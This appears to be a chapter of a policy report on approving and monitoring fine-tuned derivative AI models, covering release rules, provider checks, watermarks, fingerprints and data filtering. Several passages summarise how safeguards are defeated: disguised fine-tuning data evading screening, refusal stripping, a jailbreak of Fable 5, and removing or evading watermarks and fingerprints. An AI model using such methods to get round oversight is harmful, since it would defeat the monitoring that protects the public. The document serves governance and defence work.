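Only a government can impose release controls on unwilling companies, and it also needs people who can judge the evidence. The US body that tests new models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called CAISI. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

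Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress findings. Others think the arrangement might bring more money and attention. Both could be right, but an approver that depends on one office's goodwill will find it hard to refuse a company that office favours.

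### What an applicant would have to show

Williams and colleagues give the most specific account of what a regulated downstream developer would have to do. It would first register with the authority, stating which model it had modified, what it had changed and how it intended to use the result. Elsewhere they suggest that the developer register at the planning stage, which would give the authority some warning.

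The developer would then have to prove one of two things:

- The changes have not raised the risk to an unacceptable level, for example because the original model's safety case still holds.
- The changes may have raised the risk, but the developer has dealt with it by adding safeguards or by confining the model to a restricted environment.

The invented security model scored 45 on a hacking test with the company's filters and 58 without them. The company could rely on added safeguards to offer the model as a hosted service, if it showed that the filters work and that it vets its customers. To publish the weights, it would have to show that the risk is acceptable without the filters. This would require a worst-case result, for which the score of 58 is only a starting point.

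A developer that has removed a model's refusals must build new protections or keep the model in-house, unless the original safety case allowed for the removal.

Williams and colleagues don't list the contents of an application, but a reviewer would have trouble deciding without these:

1. the exact weights tested, and the base model they came from
2. a description of the training data and methods, including any teacher model
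3. results for the derivative and the base model under the same conditions
4. the attacker the testers had in mind, and what that attacker achieved
5. the form of release, with the safeguards that will survive it

Under the proposal, a developer must "demonstrate" that the risk is acceptable, but Williams and colleagues don't say whether it must wait for the regulator to agree before releasing the model. If it must wait, this is approval-based release. If it can release the model as soon as it files the proof, the regulator can only react afterwards, which is too late for open weights. Anyone drafting such a rule should settle this question first.

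The downstream developer also needs to see the original safety case, so Williams and colleagues say governments may have to make upstream developers share the relevant documents.

### The comparison with modified aircraft

In the US and the EU, an aircraft needs a type certificate, which shows that its design meets safety rules, before anyone can use it commercially. A company that wants to alter a certified design, say by adding winglets to save fuel, needs a supplemental type certificate. It must test and document how the change affects the whole aircraft, because a winglet with no defects can still overload the wing.

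Williams and colleagues conclude from this that regulators should judge a modification by its effect on the finished system, and that the depth of review should depend on the size of the change. Both conclusions seem right for AI models.

The comparison fails first because no government has issued an equivalent of a type certificate for GLM-5.3 or Llama, so there is no existing approval to supplement. A reviewer would have to assess the base model and the modification together. That is far more work, and it falls on the party that knows least about the base model.

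Engineers can also work out fairly well which parts of an aircraft a winglet will affect, but the effects of fine-tuning are harder to predict. Qi's team weakened models' refusals by fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data, so a reviewer can't safely limit the tests to the subject of the fine-tuning or assume that a small change has small effects.

The maker of an open-weight model also has to expect skilled adversaries to alter it further, while an aircraft modifier has to guard against weather, wear and mistakes. If a certified winglet turns out to be faulty, the authorities can ground every aircraft that has one, but nobody can withdraw a model from use once people have downloaded it.

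### The comparison with changed medicines

Medicine regulation provides two precedents. A company that wants to sell a generic drug must show that the drug is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, strength and dosage form. A company that changes a medicine it already sells must tell the regulator about minor changes and, in the EU and UK, get approval before making major ones.

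Williams and colleagues suggest that whoever modifies an AI model could show that the modified version meets the same safety benchmarks as the original, or an agreed standard. If foundation models needed approval, a major modification could require new approval.

The generic drug is the weaker half of the comparison because its maker is trying to produce the same thing more cheaply, while most people fine-tune a model to make it different. Drug regulators also have a good way to measure whether two drugs are the same. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually wants the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' levels in the blood to fall between 80% and 125%. No AI benchmark has a comparable record of predicting what happens outside the laboratory, and two models can have the same refusal rate while one is much easier to jailbreak. Even if a fine-tuned model could be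 shown to match the original, it would still be too dangerous if the original was.

Re-approval of a changed medicine is a closer comparison, because it deals with deliberate changes and sorts them by risk. But the company applying for it normally holds the licence, the manufacturing records and the trial data. A downstream developer typically lacks the equivalent records for the original model, yet has to explain the whole modified model.

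### Carpenter and Ezell on an FDA for AI

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell are more sceptical of the drug comparison. They use "approval regulation" to mean a system in which the government licenses a product only after it has gone through a minimum of experiments. They find four ways this system fits frontier AI poorly, and derivatives make most of these problems worse.

A model is harder to define as a product than a drug, which is a particular molecule in a particular dose. A model changes with every fine-tune, tool and system prompt, and the regulator must decide which of these changes make a new product. Nobody can yet put sensible probabilities on some of the harms, whereas researchers can estimate a drug's side effects by testing it on a known group of patients. The harm can also spread to people who never used the model. Responsibility is divided among many organisations,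 including the downstream developer.

Carpenter and Ezell argue against applying approval simplistically, but they don't rule it out. They think better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of these problems. Models have advanced a great deal since they wrote, and so has testing for hacking and biology capabilities. But defining the product has become harder as the number of derivatives has grown.

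### What US state laws require

No US state requires anyone to approve a frontier model before release. The main state laws require large developers to disclose information, and Illinois will also require audits.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports | No |
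| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | No |

California's law requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results in the report. No official has to read the report before the release.

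The law covers few downstream developers. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and other material modifications. But whether someone is a frontier developer also depends on how much computing they used themselves. On a natural reading, someone who downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it with little computing isn't a frontier developer, even though the finished model exceeds the threshold. Cursor's training of Composer 2 is roughly estimated at 1.8 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of the threshold.

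New York came closer to restricting releases. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped that ban and brought the law close to California's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened for developers with over $500 million in revenue. This registration covers companies, whereas Williams and colleagues propose registering each model.

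According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An annual audit might reveal that a company had ignored its own release rules, but only months after the weights became public.

The EU's one-third rule doesn't create an approval step either, since a modifier who crosses the line doesn't have to wait for permission.

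### China's filing rules

China comes closest to requiring government approval. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. A company submits its documents and test results to the local office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the national office also reviews them. The procedure is nominally a filing, but it works much like a licence because a company can't properly launch without completing it.

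An application that only calls a model someone else has already filed can use a lighter local registration. A company that fine-tunes the model is generally expected to make its own full filing, although local practice varies. Williams and colleagues want to draw roughly this distinction between using a model as it is and changing it.

The tests are much less suited to the risks in question, because a model could pass them easily and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, companies had to sample at least 1,000 questions, get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them, and show that the model refused at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. Most of the 31 listed risks concerned political content, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights.

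The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover a company that only uploads fine-tuned weights to a hub, or a developer outside the mainland who downloads them. The filing requirement therefore controls who can run a public chatbot there, but has little effect on who can get a dangerous fine-tuned model.

### What the White House restricted in 2026

The US federal government had no process for approving model releases at the start of 2026, but by the summer it had something that looked much like one. The formal part is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. It sets up classified tests of hacking ability and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then volunteer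 to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and to choose those partners with officials. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that the letter required the company to get US permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company switched off both models for every customer.

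Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the government acted after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* records that Anthropic also said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position.

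OpenAI next limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, but objected to this becoming the normal arrangement, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that companies were unsure who was in charge because one demand had come from the Commerce Department and the other from the White House.

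Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the government approves releases. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In July, after sources said the administration was choosing which companies got early access to new models, a White House official denied that the administration approves private releases. Both the claim and the denial appear in a CNBC story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

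Critics objected most to the secrecy. More than 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration about the Anthropic decision. In The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026), John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE asked what factors officials were using and argued that the First Amendment protects people who develop and use AI. If a US court agreed, it could strike down a law requiring approval before anyone publishes weights.

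### Whether those restrictions still apply, and to whom

The restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ended on 30 June, after 18 days. OpenAI described the limit on GPT-5.6 as lasting weeks, and has since released newer models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose its licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, which include working with officials on security for future models.

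The voluntary framework remains in place. The administration finalised it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the unknowns. A company can decline to take part, though after June it might reasonably be unsure of the consequences.

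The executive order doesn't mention fine-tuned or modified models. Its threshold depends on hacking ability, not training compute, so in principle the NSA could designate a derivative cheaply made very good at hacking. But the developer would have to volunteer the model, and a hobbyist probably wouldn't.

The restrictions indirectly affected derivatives of hosted models, since nobody can fine-tune a model they aren't allowed to use. They did not apply to open-weight models, and may even have made them more attractive. In July, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model for companies to fine-tune. The Indian Express, in its report on Inkling, cites the restrictions on closed models as one reason for growing American support for open ones. It adds that the companies that fine-tune Inkling could be responsible for making sure their own versions are safe.

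The Fable episode is still useful to anyone designing an approval process for derivative models. Fable and Mythos shared the same underlying technology and differed mainly in their safeguards, so officials were judging whether the added safeguards were good enough, which is the second kind of proof in Williams and colleagues' proposal. Officials changed their minds after Anthropic reportedly added another safeguard against jailbreaks. This was possible only because Anthropic hosted the model and could switch it off during the dispute.

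### How approval fails

The first problem is the number of models. Qwen alone was gaining about 200 derivatives a day on Hugging Face in August. If 1% of them needed a proper review, which is a guess, and each review took three people two weeks, this one family of models would need about 730 reviews a year and roughly 95 full-time reviewers. CAISSI's entire budget would come to about $105,000 per reviewer, before any spending on computers. Unless the rule for who must apply is very selective, reviewers will only be able to skim the applications.

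Delay matters more for AI than for most products. Open models trail closed ones by two to five months, and a 30-day review takes up between a fifth and a half of that time. By the time the approver answers, someone else may have released a stronger open model, which would make the application's estimate of marginal risk out of date. A deadline helps, but the rule must also specify what happens when the approver misses it. If silence counts as approval, an overloaded approver will let dangerous models through, but if it counts as refusal, the approver can block a model without giving a reason.

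Some developers will avoid the approval process. A company can move its fine-tuning to another country, and an individual can upload weights from a new account under an invented name. Approval then burdens the people who were already most likely to be careful. A model hub could require an approval number for uploads of certain derivatives, which would stop careless developers and some anonymous ones, but a determined person could still share the weights directly.

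The easiest mistake is probably to approve a fine-tuned model on its base model's record. An application may name a respected base model and include a long safety report and an official filing number, and only a careful reader will notice that the report and number belong to the base model. The approver can guard against this by tying each approval to a hash of the weights, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single number. The approval should also name the form of release and the test results it relies on. A later fine-tune will have a different hash, so nobody can honestly claim that the old approval covers it.

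## Building monitoring into a derivative model

An approver relies on tests run before release, so somebody still has to find out how people use the model afterwards. Where the model runs largely determines whether anyone can. A company that publishes the weights gives up the controls a hosting provider has, so it must build any monitoring mechanism into the weights file before release, and that mechanism may not last.

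### Checks on hosted derivatives

A provider that sells fine-tuning has several chances to stop a dangerous derivative. It can check who the customer is, screen the training data, test the finished model before it goes live, monitor its use and withdraw access.

Customer checks range from requiring a payment card to requiring identity documents and a stated purpose. Stricter checks deter casual misuse and make bans harder to evade, because a banned customer can't return just by using a new email address. Someone who buys or steals a verified account can still bypass them.

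To screen training data, the provider runs a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) over the examples and rejects the job if it finds too much harmful material. Halawi's team got past this kind of screening at OpenAI by disguising the data. Screening also misses cases like those Qi's team found, where training on harmless examples accidentally made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. The provider therefore also needs to test the finished model by automatically sending it harmful requests, and keep it offline if it answers too many.

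Microsoft's documentation for its Azure service described both checks in 2025. Before training, Azure scored the customer's data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and the fine-tuning job failed if the content was too severe. After training, an automated system held simulated conversations with the model, and Azure blocked deployment if the model produced harmful content too often. Customers couldn't change the thresholds. But none of those four categories covers hacking or biology, so a model fine-tuned to break into networks could probably have passed both checks.

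When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it said it would check training data with its moderation classifier and a second system built on GPT-4. It later added automatic safety tests of the finished models.

Tinker, a fine-tuning service that Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, lets customers download the models they train. Customers write their own training code, and the company runs it on open-weight models. Thinking Machines can choose whom it serves, but once a customer downloads a derivative, the company has no more control over it than anyone else who publishes weights. A reviewer of a fine-tuning service should find out early whether customers can download the weights.

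Monitoring use is hard because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a hosted security model gets a million requests a day and 100 of them come from attackers. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 10,100 alarms, of which only 90 would be real. That is too many to read, so the provider has to look for patterns across whole accounts, such as repeated alarms or a sudden change in use. Even this is difficult with a security model, because honest customers routinely attack their own systems. The provider would probably need a list of the systems each customer has permission to test.

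Tse and colleagues point out that even a company serving a closed model has a limited view of how people end up using it. If a customer builds an app on the model, the provider sees the app's requests but may know nothing about the person typing. Some customers have good reasons to refuse monitoring altogether, and in 2025 Microsoft let approved Azure customers opt out of having its staff review their prompts. A customer whose derivative was approved on the condition that someone monitors it shouldn't get this exemption.

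A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and hosts it on its own servers has to build its own monitoring and shutdown controls. It should log which version of the model answered each request, name the person who can shut the model down, and rehearse the shutdown. It helps to keep an older, safer version ready to take over, because staff will hesitate to shut down the model if that cuts off every paying customer.

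### What a maker can do about downloaded copies

A downloaded model doesn't need an internet connection, as the NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) points out. Tse and colleagues add that the developer can't trace a particular case of misuse back to its source. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for this difficulty. According to *Beyond the Binary*, it encourages open-weight developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream developers.

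Several techniques can replace part of what the provider loses, though each covers only a small part.

| Substitute | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the output | Show that a text probably came from the model | Fades when someone fine-tunes the model |
| Fingerprint | Show which model a derivative came from | Doesn't show who is using it, or for what |
| Classifier shipped with the weights | Block harmful requests and answers | The person running the model can leave it off |
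| Filtered training data | Keep dangerous knowledge out of the model | The user can supply the knowledge |

### How a watermark works

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. Providers of closed models usually add it while the model is choosing words, but a user who runs a model privately can switch that step off, so developers of open-weight models have to build the pattern into the weights. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) describes one of the more promising ways to do this.

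A language model produces text one token at a time. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h. Its last layer multiplies h by a table of weights, U, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. OpenStamp changes only this last layer.

1. The developer uses a secret key to draw up a number of "green lists", each containing a random part of the vocabulary.
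2. A first table of weights, P, rearranges h so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A second table, S, uses those numbers to select a green list, or more often a blend of several.
4. A third table, G, slightly raises the score of every token on the selected list.
5. The developer multiplies the three tables together, adds the product to U, and publishes the model with the altered layer. The original U stays secret.

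The published layer is U + GSP. Anyone who runs the model normally gets text with slightly more green tokens than expected. The selection of green tokens depends on meaning so that the pattern might survive a paraphrase.

To check a text, the developer runs it through both the original and the watermarked model and compares the probability each gives to every token:

score = average of log(probability in watermarked model ÷ probability in original model)

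If the watermarked model gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the original gives it 0.20, that token contributes log 1.5, or about +0.41. A token with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.10 contributes −0.22. Over a couple of hundred tokens, watermarked text has a higher average than ordinary text. The developer can run this test without knowing the prompt. The test requires the original weights, so outsiders would have to send texts to the developer for checking.

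Bakshi and colleagues tested 200-token passages, with the threshold set so that 1% of unwatermarked passages would trigger a false alarm. They detected at least 99.9% of watermarked passages from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. After another model paraphrased the text, they still detected 91% for Llama 2 and 79% for Mistral 7B. Compressing the model made almost no difference.

Fine-tuning the watermarked Llama 2 to follow instructions left the watermark detectable in all of its news-style passages but only 70% of its answers to instructions. Further training on general web text weakened every watermark tested, though OpenStamp held up best.

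### How long watermarks last

In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) had already tested several older watermarks against changes that people make to models for ordinary reasons. They too used the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, and they allowed a 5% false alarm rate. They trained the first two watermarks below into the model by distillation and added the other two directly to its weights.

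| Watermark | Unchanged model | Compressed to 4 bits | Merged evenly with the original | After 500 steps of fine-tuning | After 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, distilled | 99% | 98% | 50% | 35% | 22% |
| KTH, distilled | 81% | 77% | 15% | 9% | 10% |
| Unremovable | 98% | 99% | 93% | 24% | 23% |
| GaussMark | 99% | 97% | 68% | 48% | 29% |

A detector that guessed at random would score 5% in this table, so some of these watermarks were barely working after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning in the table adjusted all the weights using general web text. Training a small adapter weakened the watermarks less, as did training on mathematics. After mathematics training, the watermark stayed fairly strong in general text but weakened in mathematical text.

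OpenStamp shows the same pattern. The watermark fades fastest in the kind of text the derivative was made to produce, which makes derivatives harder to monitor. If someone fine-tunes a model to write phishing emails, the watermark will probably be weakest in those emails.

Training a watermark into a model more thoroughly makes it somewhat more resistant to fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues taught a watermark to a small GPT-2 model using about 9 billion tokens, instead of the usual 40 million or so. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, they detected the watermark in 84% of passages, compared with 73% for the usual method. The gain is small for more than 200 times the data, and they doubt that the approach is practical for large models.

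Later inventors report better results. *MarkTune* (2025) trains a stronger version of GaussMark into the weights and reports that the watermark is very robust to attack. *WAPITI* (2024) transfers a base model's watermark into an existing fine-tuned version while keeping what the model learned from fine-tuning. Inventors have often overestimated their own safeguards, so it would be sensible to wait until other researchers have attacked both methods before relying on either.

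OpenStamp also can't protect most derivatives, because it doesn't work for a model whose original weights are already public. Anyone could subtract the old layer from the new one and recover the watermark. Someone who fine-tunes GLM or Qwen starts from public weights. Fine-tuning may alter the last layer a little, but a user could still try putting the base model's layer back. The method is for upstream developers to apply before the first release, in the hope that enough of the watermark survives in the derivatives.

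At a 1% false alarm rate, a platform that used such a watermark would also wrongly flag 10,000 of every million texts written by people. Even a correct result would identify only the model, which thousands of strangers may have downloaded.

### How a fingerprint works

A fingerprint identifies a model rather than the text it generates. Unlike a hash, it should survive fine-tuning, so an investigator can link a derivative to its parent.

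Measuring how far the weights have moved isn't a reliable way to identify derivatives. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) compared Llama 2 with several models of the same design. By one measure of distance, Llemma, a derivative of Llama 2, was 189 away from it, while Amber, which isn't derived from Llama 2, was only 145 away. Other derivatives were less than 3 away. A threshold strict enough to exclude Amber would therefore have missed Llemma.

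The paper's own method plants a secret question and answer.

1. The publisher makes up ten secret keys, which are strings of odd characters that no ordinary user would type, and one fixed answer.
2. It trains the model to give that answer whenever it sees a key. It mixes in 50 ordinary examples, to keep the model from degenerating. For the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, this took less than a minute on one processor.
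3. It releases the model and keeps the keys secret.
4. When it suspects that somebody's model is a derivative, it enters the keys and counts how often the fixed answer comes back.

To test this, the researchers fingerprinted 11 models and then fine-tuned each on tens of thousands of ordinary examples. The paper reports a 100% success rate for the method as a whole before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the rate depended on the version of the method.

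| Version | What the investigator needs | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, all weights trained | Ability to send prompts | 32% to 44% for ten models, 78% for the other |
| Prompt written as a dialogue | Ability to send prompts | 100% in 11 of 12 tests, 75% in the other |
| Private adapter kept by the publisher | The derivative's weights | 100% for all 11 models |

The third version suits a model hub, which has the weights. The second would suit a case like Composer 2, where Cursor hosted the model and didn't at first name its base. But after one round of fine-tuning, the larger Llama 2 gave the secret answer to 36% of prompts that only resembled a key, so someone probing the model might find the fingerprint by accident and train it out.

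The publisher has to plant such a fingerprint before release, so it doesn't work for models already in circulation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) by searching for prompts that a base model and its derivatives already answer in a characteristic way. They tested the method on five base models and about 700 modified versions, and report a high detection rate with almost no false alarms.

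*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies derivatives by the internal pattern that makes a model refuse a request. The method identified most of the 76 derivatives tested, including fine-tuned and merged ones. But it is vulnerable to changes that break a model's safety training, and safety investigators most want to trace the derivatives that have been changed this way.

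*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Vasilakos, 2026) presents the newest of these methods, which tracks how a model's calculations develop as it processes text and stores the result in less than a third of a megabyte. Vasilakos reports that the method still works after fine-tuning, merging, compression and attempts to defeat it. If other researchers confirm this, a hub could check every upload against a library of known base models and correct false or missing labels.

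Even a perfect fingerprint would show only where a model's weights came from. A harmless translation tool and a hacking tool built on Qwen would both be identified as Qwen. A method that traces weights would probably also miss R1's contribution to DeepSeek's distilled models, which are Qwen models trained on R1's outputs.

### Classifiers shipped with the weights

A developer can publish a separate classifier alongside an open model. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, classifies a request or an answer as harmful or harmless. Whoever runs the main model decides whether to use the classifier and what to block.

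Supplying a classifier with the model works well for an honest company that wants to host a derivative and can't afford to build its own filters. It won't stop a user who wants harmful answers, since that user can leave the classifier out. Developers deciding whether to release open weights should therefore not count it as protection against deliberate misuse.

The maker should also retest the classifier with the derivative. A classifier trained on ordinary chat may not recognise a dangerous answer in specialist code or laboratory shorthand, and fine-tuning is usually meant to produce specialist output.

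### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Another approach is to make the model less dangerous to begin with, so that a lack of monitoring matters less. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving a dangerous subject out of a model's training data prevents somebody from teaching it to the model later.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. They searched the training documents for terms on a blocklist, and more than 90% contained too few to be flagged. The strictest version discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% to 9% of the total. In a gentler version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of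 the computing used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Dombrowski's team used, whereas guessing should score 25%. That makes the 55% that Dombrowski's team recorded for the smallest Llama model much less impressive. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and also ran a version of the test in which the model had to judge each answer separately.

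On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models were substantially resistant, lasting more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The results of harmless fine-tuning are also encouraging for derivatives. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly broke the safeguards added after training.

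The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia processors, which would cost about $140 if each rents for $4 an hour. An attack this small doesn't show that filtered models can withstand an attacker with a budget in the millions, like the one OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss.

A filtered model can also use information that somebody gives it. When the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. They could prevent this with "circuit breaking", extra training that scrambles the model's internal processing of a harmful topic. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This weakness matters more than it would have a few years ago, because today's models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the information with a search tool may not gain much from having the model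 read it.

Teaching a model false facts about biological threats did not work as a safeguard, although it sounds like a stronger version of filtering. Filtered models often scored higher on tests of biological threat knowledge after this training.

Another limit is that the models were small and never learned to act as chatbots. The method also removes knowledge of a fairly separate subject, and it is much harder to see how a developer could filter out hacking without also making the model bad at programming. In *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026), a Financial Times report, Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago objects that a model that has no knowledge of a danger may not detect when someone is using it maliciously.

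The maker of a derivative can't filter data that the upstream developer has already used, but it can choose a filtered base model, such as gpt-oss, and keep dangerous material out of its own fine-tuning data. For a hosted derivative, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider could keep the dangerous knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users.

### Training a model to resist tampering

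*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented TAR, a method meant to protect models after their main training. During further training, TAR simulates attempts to undo a safeguard and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. The paper described TAR as the first method to prove robust under its tests and called progress on the problem tractable.

Later tests by Qi's team in 2024 and Che and colleagues in 2025, both cited by O'Brien and colleagues, found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien's team left TAR out of their own comparison, partly because it was resource-intensive and delicate to run. TAR is now mostly useful as a warning to reviewers. If a developer says its safeguards survive tampering, the reviewer should look for an attack run by someone who didn't invent them.

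### Models stripped of safeguards

People can now remove an open model's refusals cheaply and with little skill, and many do. According to Michigan Public, in May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024. The Irish Times reports that the developer of one popular tool counts more than 3,500 models made with it, which have been downloaded 13 million times.

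These figures overlap, so adding them would count some models twice. Both also leave out models that were made with other techniques or never shared. The download figure comes from someone with an interest in a high number, and it counts file downloads rather than users. Even so, stripped models seem to be unusually popular. They make up only around 0.2% of the models on Hugging Face, but the figure works out to about 3,700 downloads per model, while most models there have fewer than 200.

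The evidence on how people use uncensored models is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public mentions pornography, advice on a cybercrime forum, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who said they had used an uncensored model to research explosives. The models also have legitimate uses, such as security research and simulating terrorist attacks for the police.

### What model hubs can do

A hub is the only place where anyone can still act on a derivative model after its maker has published it. The hub can take the model down, restrict it to approved users, or warn visitors. It can also refuse uploads that lack basic information. According to Michigan Public, the International AI Safety Report notes that hubs can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes.

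Judging purpose is difficult because the same stripped model can help a security researcher or a fraudster. GitHub, which hosts code, takes both kinds of use into account in its policy. It told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows code that people could use to develop malware because such code has educational value.

Removing models from a hub also sends people elsewhere to get them. The stripping tool's developer is already working to keep it available in case hubs start taking down the models. Restricting downloads might still be worth doing, since someone acting on impulse may not search for long, but the hub would probably learn less about the people who left.

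A hub could more easily require good records. The evidence that it should comes from *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study of what happens to licence terms that forbid certain uses, such as surveillance or malware, as people build one model on another.

Their data covers 2.1 million model pages on Hugging Face in October 2025, with about a million links between parents and derivatives. They found 1,916 original models with use restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants. At each step, they checked whether the descendant's public information still mentioned any use restriction.

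The share of derivative models that kept a visible restriction fell by half about every 1.31 generations. At that rate, about 59% of direct derivatives would keep one, 35% of the next generation and 20% of the one after. Merging adds to the loss. When a merged model had one restricted parent and one unrestricted parent, its maker chose a permissive licence 6.6% of the time, compared with 4.5% when all the parents were restricted.

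Xu and colleagues also asked how often an outsider could tell from public evidence whether any restriction applied. After one step, this was possible for only 38% of models. The share rose to a little over half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because fewer than one in five models there can be checked.

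The first step away from the original model matters more in practice than the horizon. Few people use models seven steps away, and an outsider already can't check most of the models one step away. A licence may still bind a developer who never mentions it, but it will be hard to enforce if nobody can tell that it applies. Many popular base models, including DeepSeek's, have permissive licences with no use restrictions to pass on.

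Xu and colleagues then simulated three rules that a hub might adopt. Under two of them, a model with no clear licence would inherit its terms from its ancestors. These rules did not change the horizon when the hub enforced them for fewer than half of such models, because many models have no ancestor with a clear licence. The third rule required every model to declare its terms and treated a model as restricted if it had no terms to inherit. With 75% enforcement, the average horizon rose from 7 steps to almost 20.

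Part of that improvement comes from how the simulation counts success. Treating an unlabelled model as restricted gives everyone a definite answer, but it may be wrong. A hub that adopted the rule would impose restrictions on some models whose original developers never wanted any. A better rule might require the uploader to name the parent model and the hub to check the claim with a fingerprint. The hub could then copy the parent model's terms automatically.

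### What nobody knows how to measure yet

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) covers monitoring more broadly, drawing on three workshops in 2025 and a review of the research. It sorts monitoring into categories and lists the gaps, barriers and open questions in each. Workshop participants repeatedly asked for guidance on incident monitoring and field studies. According to Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, there are no validated methods, agreed metrics or standard processes for monitoring AI systems in use.

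Without agreed metrics, a company's claim that it monitors its model can mean almost anything, so an approver can ask for numbers. The company could have its own staff pose as attackers, then report how many of them the system caught, how many honest customers it flagged, and how long it took to close an account after the first alarm. These figures wouldn't be comparable between companies, but a company that can't produce them probably hasn't tested its monitoring.

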